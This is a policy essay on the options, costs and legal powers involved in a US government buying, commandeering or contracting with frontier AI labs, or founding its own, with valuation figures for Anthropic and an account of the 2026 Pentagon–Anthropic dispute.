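# Buying or Commandeering Existing AI Labs Versus Building a State Lab From Scratch

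## What a frontier lab consists of, and the ways a state could get one

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the best available level. The leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. A government that wants its own program at that level can acquire one of these companies, order or pay one to work for it, or found a laboratory and try to catch up. Governments have done all of this before, with railways, aircraft and the atomic bomb. AI labs are unusual because some of what makes them valuable is very easy to copy, some of it is impossible to take, and others own much of the expensive hardware.

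People usually call this nationalization, but the term is too broad to be very useful. It can mean that a government owns some shares in a lab or that it directs the researchers' daily work.

### How the question reached Washington

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the idea its best-known form in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build AI more capable than people, and that the leading labs would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into it. The same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Gibbons (2026) quotes that line in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* as an example of a nuclear analogy that misleads AI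 policy. In April 2025, the company Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study of how such a project might run and how it might fail, which drew on more than 100 interviews.

In 2026, with investors valuing the largest labs in the trillions of dollars, the debate widened from national security to who should own the labs. In June, Sanders proposed in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that a public fund hold half the stock of the big AI firms. The same week, President Trump said the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

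Some on the left wanted the state to take more than the half Sanders proposed. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argued for this, and in October the journalist Spencer Ackerman published *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Three days later, his *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) added that nationalization should not rescue the owners. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, rejected every version, from outright ownership to profit-sharing "partnerships". Khanna's *Who should own AI?* (2026) argued that the state does better as referee than as main player. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) praised Sanders's aims but argued for other means.

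### The parts of a lab

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in files, and anyone with the files and enough chips can run the model without help from the lab that made it. A state could buy or seize a copy, or it could rent access as ordinary customers do, by sending requests to a model that stays on servers the lab controls. A lab that hands over a copy still has the original, so it can carry on working, but it loses exclusivity.

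The same fact makes weights attractive to thieves. In an investigation that ran from 2022 to early 2024, anonymous insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing weights. Harris and Harris accept that most labs have tightened security somewhat since. Weights also become outdated, so a government that holds only a lab's current model falls behind when the lab finishes the next one.

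Code and research methods include the software that runs training, the datasets, and the records of which experiments worked and which failed. Most of this is also in files, which a state could buy, license, seize or copy. An outsider would get less from these files than from the weights, because anyone can run a model, but only people who understand a training method can use it. Some of the method is tacit knowledge, which people and teams have not written down and nobody can seize.

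Aschenbrenner puts the core research team of a national project at a few hundred people. A state cannot buy or copy these researchers, and seizing a lab does not oblige them to keep working there. The state might not want to keep all of them, either. Harris and Harris report that Chinese nationals make up a large fraction of frontier researchers at American labs, and a secret program would have trouble getting security clearances for many of them.

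Compute means the chips, data centers and power that train and run models. Anthropic rents most of what it uses. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth hundreds of billions of dollars over about two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to its amended stock-market filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its suppliers include Google, Amazon and SpaceX (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*), and two of the three own competing labs.

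So a state that acquired Anthropic would take over its compute leases and the duty to keep paying for them. To own the machines, it would have to acquire those separately from their owners. The leases would still be valuable. Anthropic says compute under short-term commitments costs it significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year ones, and it attributed much of its third-quarter operating loss to the short-term commitments. A new lab without long-term contracts, whether public or private, would probably start out paying the higher prices. By contrast, Google DeepMind's parent company owns data centers and designs its own chips, but the lab has no separate shares to buy.

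A new owner would inherit a lab's customer contracts and the revenue from them, but could not make customers renew. Rijo counts more than 11,900 customers who each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, including about 250 who each brought more than $10 million. Renewal may be most doubtful among foreign firms, which would be sending data to an arm of the US government. Anthropic puts its net revenue retention (what existing customers spend now, compared with a year earlier) at roughly 900 percent, but spending that has grown so recently is little guide to whether customers would stay under a new owner.

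The last part is investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that Anthropic has raised well over a hundred billion dollars and still has most of it. A buyer of the whole firm would also get that cash, which would offset part of the price. But investors provide new funding because they expect a return, and Harris and Harris think even a national project would have to keep offering them one, for example by passing on the profits from models that it can sell securely.

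### The routes, and what each lets the state decide

A state that wants control of a lab especially wants to decide when a training run starts and stops, who holds the weights afterwards, and whether the public gets the model.

Purchase means acquiring a firm, or a stake in it, by agreement with its owners. Owning the whole firm settles all three points, but a stake may settle none of them. At Anthropic, for example, a single share that belongs to the founders' holding company carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, while a trust elects the majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders could therefore outvote a state that had bought every ordinary share on the market. Mowshowitz reads the documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust as well. Buying control therefore requires persuading a small group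 of people, whatever the share price. A state could also acquire shares by agreement without paying for them. Under one proposal that Tech Times described in June, OpenAI would donate shares to the government.

Compulsory taking means acquiring property by law without the owner's consent. When the US government takes private property, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation. The government can take a whole company or a single asset, such as a copy of a model's weights.

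Sanders's plan fits this definition, although he calls it a one-time 50 percent tax payable in stock, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders proposes having government take half of Anthropic and OpenAI*. "We're not buying it. We're getting it," he said, as Fortune (2026) reported. If courts accepted the tax label, the government might owe the owners nothing. Stock alone would not give the government much control of Anthropic, where half of the ordinary voting shares would carry about a quarter of the general vote. The plan would give the government more control through equal representation on each company's board. It would also make firms with other businesses separate them from their AI work, which would give labs like Google DeepMind shares that a state could hold.

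Commandeering means directing a firm's output, capacity or management by government order while its owners keep their shares. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) names Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put government orders ahead of others, as one legal way to bring private developers into a national project. The lab keeps its model weights and employees, and must comply only with what the order covers. A lab that disagrees with the order has an incentive to read it narrowly. At least one lab already had poor relations with the government. Anthropic spent part of 2026 in a dispute with the Pentagon that Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described as unresolved in June.

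Under the contracting route, the state funds and directs a program that private firms carry out, and it has only the control that the contract gives it. Aschenbrenner expected something of this kind and compared it to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. It might be a joint venture between cloud companies, labs and government that works as a state project without literal nationalization. Most of the specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed, some of them inside government, doubted that the state could run frontier research day to day. They would limit its role to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command.

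A new state lab is one that a government founds, staffs and runs without taking over an existing firm. The state would have complete control of the lab's model but would have to build it first. Harris and Harris concluded from talks with dozens of agencies that if one department oversaw a national project, it would probably be the Department of Energy, which has run supercomputers and guarded nuclear secrets for decades.

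| Route | Who starts and stops training | Who holds the weights | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of a whole firm | State | State | State |
| Purchase of a minority stake | The firm's managers and board | Firm | The firm's managers and board |
| Compulsory taking of a whole firm | State | State | State |
| Compulsory taking of a copy of the weights | Firm | Both | Firm, unless another law stops it |
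| Commandeering | State, within the order | Firm, unless the order demands a copy | State, if the order covers release |
| Contracting route | State for the work it funds | Whichever side the contract names | State for contract models, firm for the rest |
| New state lab | State | State | State |

In practice the routes can overlap. Barnett and Scher suggest that a public-private partnership could begin with the modest aim of keeping a national lead and later become full nationalization. A state that buys a lab may also have to build new facilities. Harris and Harris knew of several teams studying whether engineers could retrofit an existing data center to withstand a determined foreign intelligence service, and the preliminary answer in 2025 was no. If that still holds, a government that takes over a lab for security will need new data centers, just as it would if it started from scratch.

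### State access and national lead

People who want a government program tend to conflate two goals, state access and national lead. State access means the government can run the best models for its own purposes and on terms it accepts. National lead is how many months a country's developers are ahead of everyone else's.

A country can lead in AI while its government lacks access to the technology. Harris and Harris describe something close to this in the United States of early 2025. They heard repeatedly that some labs filter what they tell officials, and they note that US agencies may not spy on American companies while Chinese agencies do. A breakthrough at an American lab might therefore help the Chinese government before it helped the US government. Their claim that there is no lead to lose until the labs are secure seems too strong, because a rival that stole a model's weights would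 still need the compute to run it widely and the researchers to improve it. Still, it is a fair warning that a lead measured only between companies can overstate the lead between countries.

A government that seized a frontier lab's weights could be running one of the best models in the world within days if it had enough compute. If the lab's researchers then resigned, the government would still have the model, but the country's lead would start to shrink.

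The two goals also call for different purchases. For access, a state needs a copy of the weights on machines it trusts or a dependable contract for use, plus a way to get the next version. It does not need to buy the lab's shares. For a lead, it needs the whole organization to keep working quickly, and sources disagree about how a takeover would affect that. Barnett and Scher think that centralizing several projects could speed up the work and extend the lead, though they consider such a race unacceptably dangerous. Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, expects stagnation, because officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support and competition would no longer test those choices. Both effects could plausibly occur at once. Pooling puts more chips behind one training run but removes rival teams that would have tried something else, so the net effect depends on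 whether chips or ideas are scarcer at the time.

A government might not find out quickly which effect was stronger. Barnett and Scher warn that foreign developers can deliberately make a model underperform on tests, which makes it hard to tell how far ahead anyone is.

Several of the 2026 proposals have little to do with either goal. Sanders wants the public to share in the profits and the government to be able to block decisions that hurt citizens. A plan could achieve both without giving the Pentagon a copy of any model or extending American developers' lead.

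## What it would cost to buy the firms

Anthropic is the easiest frontier lab to price, because its shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026. A buyer multiplies the share price by the number of shares, adds a premium to persuade the owners to sell, and subtracts the firm's cash. At early December prices, this comes to roughly $2.5 trillion for Anthropic alone. The buyer would also take on the firm's debts and long contracts, which are easy to count twice.

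### Share price and share count

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83, and they closed their first day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (2026). AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives a low of $73.85 in late November. On the morning of December 4, the shares set a record of $124.17 and dropped to $114.44 within minutes, according to *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻.

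The number of shares is harder to determine. Cape Fear Advisors, an investment newsletter, used the final prospectus to put it at 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the offering, or 13.37 billion if the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra. Anthropic (2026) announced when the offering closed that the banks had used the full option, so the larger number applies.

Anthropic has also promised shares it has not yet issued. Its staff hold options and unvested stock units that could become about 2.8 billion shares, based on the November 10 filing figures in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). Amazon holds notes that convert into another 1.55 billion. Cape Fear Advisors used the final prospectus to reach a total of 18.14 billion shares, including all such shares. The fully diluted value is that total multiplied by the share price.

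| Share price | When | Value of 13.37 billion shares outstanding | Value of 18.14 billion shares, fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | Offer price, November 18 | $1.11 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
| $97 | First day's close, November 19 | $1.30 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| $73.85 | Low, late November | $0.99 trillion | $1.34 trillion |
| $114.44 | Morning of December 4 | $1.53 trillion | $2.08 trillion |

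A lot of the confusion in the press comes from the two ways of counting shares, with and without those that have been promised. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which is right only if promised shares are included. Someone buying the whole firm would mostly have to include them, since Amazon and the staff would all expect payment.

A state could save a little. An Anthropic subsidiary called the Public Benefit Fund holds 847 million of the company's shares, and whoever bought the company would own the subsidiary. This would save up to $97 billion at the December 4 price, provided Anthropic has not given the shares away by then. The state could also replace unvested staff stock with a promise of later pay, but that would only postpone the cost.

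A convertible loan can be worth far more than its face value. Amazon lent $6.2 billion through notes convertible into 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. At $114.44 a share, those shares are worth $211 billion, or 34 times the loan. Amazon converted some of the notes at the offering and still holds the rest. The fully diluted count already includes the shares the remaining notes would become, so adding those notes as debt would count them twice.

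### The premium for control

Most shareholders who wanted to sell at the market price have already done so. Buyers of listed American companies therefore tend to offer about 20 to 40 percent more. Nippon Steel offered 40 percent over the market price for US Steel in December 2023. For Anthropic, a 30 percent premium on $2.08 trillion would be about $620 billion, bringing the price to $2.70 trillion.

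A government might have to pay more than a private buyer because it has trouble keeping a bid secret. Congress would have to approve the money, and the share price would probably climb while Congress debated. The government would then pay a premium on a price that the bid had already raised. Threats could lower the price, because owners who expect a later government to take their shares for less may accept a modest offer now.

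France's buyout of the electricity company EDF is a useful precedent because the sums and dates are public. In July 2022 the prime minister announced that the state, which already owned about 84 percent of EDF, would take the rest. Two weeks later the finance ministry offered €12 a share, 53 percent above the price on the eve of the announcement. The whole operation, including EDF's convertible bonds, was to cost about €9.7 billion. Employee shareholders and other small investors fought the offer in court, and the state became sole owner only in June 2023.

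The French government already controlled EDF and faced no rival bidder, yet it paid a 53 percent premium and needed eleven months. The same premium on Anthropic would bring the price to about $3.2 trillion. That estimate may be too high. EDF's shares were cheap partly because the government had made the company sell power below market prices, so some of the premium compensated shareholders for that policy. Washington would probably need at least eleven months, since it would start with no shares and no control.

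### Cash, debts and compute commitments

Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion before the offering. The offering raised another $91.6 billion, and seven of Anthropic's suppliers, including Google and Nvidia, bought $26.0 billion of stock in a private sale at the same price. These three amounts total about $240 billion, less fees and whatever Anthropic has spent since the summer. The $81 billion that many outlets reported leaves out both the private sale and the banks' extra shares.

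Subtracting the cash from the price with a 30 percent premium leaves about $2.46 trillion. But the state could not take that cash and keep Anthropic running as before, because the lab needs it to pay for compute.

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $276 billion to $901 billion, partly because Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, and journalists had to add up the contracts themselves. Tully counted seven infrastructure agreements worth $630 billion and found that about 70 percent of that, some $441 billion, was non-cancellable, so Anthropic would owe it whether or not it used the capacity. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reached a lower total from the same filing. The lowest figure, at least $276.2 billion in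 Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), covers only what Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft regardless of use.

Anthropic then disclosed a total of $895.4 billion in its amended filings. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) separates out $213.8 billion that is conditional or that the parties can terminate, which leaves about $680 billion firm. The November 10 amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The new total includes a few purchases other than compute, but it comes from the company and replaces the $630 billion figure.

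Adding the full $900.9 billion in compute contracts to the purchase price would overstate the cost of buying the lab. The payments run until 2045 and buy compute that the lab would need anyway, and investors already account for them when they value the shares. The contracts are an asset as long as they are cheaper than short-term compute, as they are in late 2026. They would become a burden if compute prices fell, or if the lab lost customers after the takeover and could not use all the compute.

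The government would also have to budget for the contracts. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If the second figure includes the first, the payments average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 through 2030. US law generally bars federal agencies from committing money that Congress has not yet provided. The government would therefore probably have to keep Anthropic as a separate state-owned company or get special permission from Congress.

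### OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI plans to list in 2027 and has no daily share price yet. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, according to WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*. That valuation is old for a market in which Anthropic went from $965 billion on paper in May to more than twice that, fully diluted, in early December. OpenAI's owners would surely ask for a price that reflected Anthropic's rise.

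xAI belongs to SpaceX, whose June offering valued the whole company at $1.765 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors. The shares rose 19 percent on their first day, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, which took the value to about $2.1 trillion. In August, 每日经济新闻 reported that a fall of nearly 13 percent had wiped out $210 billion, which implies that about $1.4 trillion was left. Most of this has little to do with AI models. When SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, the deal reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion and the rest of the company at $1 trillion. A state that wanted only the lab would have to persuade SpaceX to separate it from the rockets and satellites.

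Google DeepMind has no shares of its own and would be even harder to separate from its parent company, Alphabet. Its models run inside Google's search engine, office software and cloud service, and it trains them in data centers that the rest of the company also uses.

Alphabet would have to decide which staff, chips, data and patents belonged to its AI lab before anyone could price the lab. Alphabet would also want a license to keep using the lab's models, and the new owner would want a contract to keep using Alphabet's data centers. The alternative is to buy all of Alphabet, which investors valued at more than $4 trillion in January 2026. That purchase would include YouTube, Android and 13.4 percent of Anthropic.

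### Who could refuse to sell

A private buyer normally takes over a company by merger. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, the board has to approve a merger before the shareholders vote on it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the firm, elects directors who could block a sale in the board vote. The founders could block it in the shareholder vote.

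A high price might not persuade Anthropic's board. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Directors who thought a government would run the lab recklessly would have a defensible legal reason to reject a high offer. They could also decide that public ownership would serve the purpose better.

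A state could get a large stake without buying from the founders by buying the shares of Amazon and Google, which own 14.6 and 13.4 percent. Strategic partners like these mostly hold nonvoting stock, but it generally converts to voting stock when sold to an unrelated buyer. The state would then have real influence in a shareholder vote, but the founders would still outvote it.

A buyer of OpenAI would need the agreement of the OpenAI Foundation, a charity. The foundation held about 26 percent of the company after a restructuring in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft, but it alone appoints the directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee the foundation and could object if it sold too cheaply or gave up its mission.

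Elon Musk controls the votes at SpaceX, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a narrow majority of the votes at Alphabet. Ten people (the seven founders of Anthropic, Musk, Page and Brin) could therefore block three of the four purchases, even if the other shareholders accepted the price. A government that failed to persuade them would have to use its legal powers.

### Net cost and public debt

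Buying a firm is less wasteful than a trillion-dollar price suggests, because the state owns a valuable company afterwards. The net cost is the price minus what the firm is worth once the state owns it. If the state pays $1.5 trillion for a firm that then loses 40 percent of its value, the firm is still worth $900 billion, so the net cost is $600 billion.

A premium raises the net cost. If the state paid 30 percent over the market price in the same example, or $1.95 trillion, its net cost would be $1.05 trillion. With Anthropic's December 4 numbers, the net cost after a 30 percent premium and a 40 percent fall would be about $1.45 trillion.

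A 40 percent fall in value is plausible. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that Anthropic's fair value would drop by 70 to 81 percent from $965 billion if it kept less than 35 cents of each dollar of revenue after direct costs. A government could cause that by moving chips from paying customers to its own research. The government would still get something for its money, because chips used to design defenses against cyberattacks are useful even if no investor would pay for the result. The premium moves money from taxpayers to shareholders without destroying any value, whereas much of the value that customers and researchers created is lost if they leave.

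The state can also profit from buying a firm. EDF lost €17.9 billion in 2022, while France was buying it, and earned €10 billion the next year. The US government gained about $23 billion from rescuing the insurer AIG during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, though the Treasury lost about $11 billion on its rescue of General Motors in the same crisis.

Even if the net cost were small, the government would have to raise the full price first. The public debt already roughly equals a year's national output, and borrowing $2.46 trillion would add about another 8 percent of output. At 4 percent interest, this would cost nearly $100 billion a year, before counting any profits from the lab. Lenders may be partly reassured because the government would own an asset against the debt. But neither the usual debt figures nor the legal limit on federal borrowing subtracts the value of company shares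 the government owns.

Congress set the federal debt limit at $41.1 trillion in July 2025, and the debt passed $38 trillion that autumn. After another year of deficits, a purchase this large would probably not fit under the limit. Congress might then have to approve both the purchase and a higher limit, and the Democrats who take over both chambers in January would have to agree.

### Smaller stakes and better timing

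In June, President Trump suggested that the government might take stakes in AI labs, as it had done with the chipmaker Intel ten months earlier. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share, which was below the market price. It paid with grants it had already promised the company. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so the stake gave it hardly any control over Intel.

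The same percentage of Anthropic's outstanding shares would cost about $150 billion at the December 4 price. Anthropic has no comparable unpaid grants for the government to convert, so the government would have to find the money elsewhere, unless Congress made the company hand over shares, as Sanders's bill would. Either way, the public would get a share of the profits but no say over training or the weights.

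A government can gain some control over a company without paying to buy it by using a golden share, a single share that lets its holder veto certain decisions, however little of the company the holder owns. The US government got one in June 2025 as a condition of letting Nippon Steel buy US Steel. The president can use it to block a move of the headquarters or a transfer of jobs abroad, for example. A golden share in an AI lab could let the government veto the release of a dangerous model, the sale of weights or a merger with a foreign company.

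A veto would cost very little next to $2.5 trillion, though shareholders might want something in return if it made their stock less valuable. The holder could block the lab's decisions but could not order it to train a model for the military or to put its best researchers on safety work. The government had leverage over US Steel because it could have blocked the sale. With a lab that is not trying to merge, it would need to offer something else, such as faster permits for power plants or a large contract.

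Another way to pay less is to wait. Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make a case for buying after a market collapse. The idea has some appeal because prices are so unstable. Anthropic's record price on December 4 was 68 percent above its low of the previous week. Some analysts also think the shares are far too expensive. According to Constantin, the research firm New Constructs said in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion. That was not much more than the cash it held at the time.

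But a collapse would probably come because customers had stopped paying for AI or because a rival had overtaken the lab. The state would pay less, but for a weaker company that still owed data-center owners hundreds of billions of dollars. Researchers whose stock had lost most of its value might already have left. Waiting makes sense for a government that wants a cheap public stake and can go years without one, but not for a government that thinks it needs the best models soon, because nobody can say when a crash will come.

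*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, proposes that private companies develop AGI, or artificial general intelligence, and that people, funds and governments worldwide buy shares in them, rather than the state buying the labs. The host country would regulate the companies and protect investors against expropriation. Bostrom compares this with a national project like the Manhattan Project and with international bodies like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and open investment looks better on several counts. It lets other countries share in the gains, which gives them less reason to race or sabotage. It also relies on companies, stock markets and property law that already exist, which is an important advantage if AGI is only a few years away.

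Bostrom calls the model very imperfect, and its benefits depend on who can afford shares. Someone with no savings gets nothing from a rising share price unless a government or fund invests on their behalf. Foreign shareholders would also have to trust the US government not to seize the company when it became most valuable.

Anthropic's listing moved some way toward this model, since investors in many countries can now buy the stock. But the founders kept their majority of the vote, which showed that a company can be widely owned while a few people still control it. Bostrom's plan would rely on regulation and stronger rules for running the companies to do what a state owner would otherwise do. A government that thinks it can write and enforce such rules has much less reason to spend $2.5 trillion on a lab.

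## Legal powers to take over or direct a lab

No US law in force in December 2026 clearly lets the president take over an AI lab in peacetime. The president can ask a lab to cooperate, end government purchases from it, require it to fill government orders first or bar it from serving foreigners. Taking the company would almost certainly require a new act of Congress.

| Power | What the government needs first | What it can make a lab do | Who can stop it |
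|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary request | Nothing | Nothing | The lab, by declining |
| Procurement pressure | Business to withhold, or a formal finding that a supplier is a risk | Choose between the government's terms and losing its business | Courts, if officials are punishing speech or skipping required steps |
| Priority order under the Defense Production Act | A presidential finding that the order promotes national defense | Serve the government first, and perhaps accept a contract it does not want | Courts, or Congress by letting the Act expire |
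| Export control | A Commerce Department decision that a technology needs a license | Keep a model from foreigners | Mainly Congress, because courts can review little |
| Requisition under a specific statute | Whatever that statute requires, often a war or a refused military order | Hand over a plant or other property | Courts |
| Act of Congress to acquire a firm | Majorities in both chambers and the president's signature | Almost anything, if the government pays for what it takes | 41 senators, the president or the courts |

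### Requests

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the NSA. The labs had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on December 5, the two companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

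The labs could legally decline a request. Small requests can still work. In the early 1980s, the NSA persuaded many academic cryptographers to show it their papers before publication, under a voluntary scheme that a mostly academic committee had recommended. A pause in research is a much bigger request, especially for a lab that does not know whether its rivals will pause too.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

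US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

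That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

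Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that the Pentagon threatened at the meeting to either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without Anthropic's agreement. The supply-chain label is meant for suppliers who could expose the military to spying or sabotage. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, pointed out that the threats were hard to reconcile, since the label implies that Claude is a danger to national defense and using the Act implies that it is essential.

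Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. This could have hurt the company far more than losing a $200 million agreement, because Amazon and Google are defense contractors and supply much of Anthropic's compute. Hegseth formalized the supply-chain designation on March 3. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

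The Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached nearly opposite conclusions.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had punished it without giving it a chance to respond. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic right after calling it a security risk. But she accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes.

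The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was much more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, although its order acknowledged that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority found ample support for the view that Claude posed the kind of risk that a 2018 procurement law covers.

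At the May hearing, the two judges who later formed the majority stressed that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability is enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any lab's models.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's ruling rejects the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

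The Pentagon never got Claude on its own terms. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, reported that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers by June. Anthropic lost a customer but still listed in November at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. The pressure may have worked better on other labs. Rozenshtein noted reports that several had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had accepted them for classified work too. But a government that wants a particular model has a weak bargaining position if its main threat is to stop using that model.

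### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the military could get steel and other supplies ahead of civilian buyers. The Act is in force in early December 2026, but most of it expires on December 11. Congress moved the expiry date back from September 30 in a short-term spending law, which President Trump signed on September 2 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*).

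Congress might extend the Act again in time, but it has missed the deadline before. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense lists lapses from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. During a lapse, the president cannot use the Act to issue new priority orders.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains that a few of the act's provisions do not expire with the rest. One protects companies from some antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-sponsored agreement. This might help labs that wanted to share security research, or even to pause together.

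The rest of the Act has three parts, called titles. Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, and the Trump administration was using it heavily in the fall of 2026. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants, all from a $1 billion fund. The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion for the Act in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Even if Congress let the Pentagon spend all of that on Anthropic stock, it could buy only about 2 percent of the outstanding shares at the December 4 price.

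Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies. The Biden administration used this power to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests, under an executive order that the government has since withdrawn.

Title I is the part that lets the government compel a company to act, and it contains two powers. The government regularly uses the first, which makes a company fill a defense order before its other orders. Applied to a lab, this would give the Pentagon priority access to a model that other customers can also use. The second, much broader power lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense. The government used this power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War. Presidents have barely used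 it since, apart from the coronavirus pandemic, so courts have had little chance to decide how far it goes.

Rozenshtein argues that much depends on whether the government orders an existing product or a new one. Under the Act's regulations, a company can normally reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Some agencies believe they can order new products anyway, but the Act does not clearly grant that power, and the Supreme Court has been skeptical of presidents who claim sweeping authority from vague laws.

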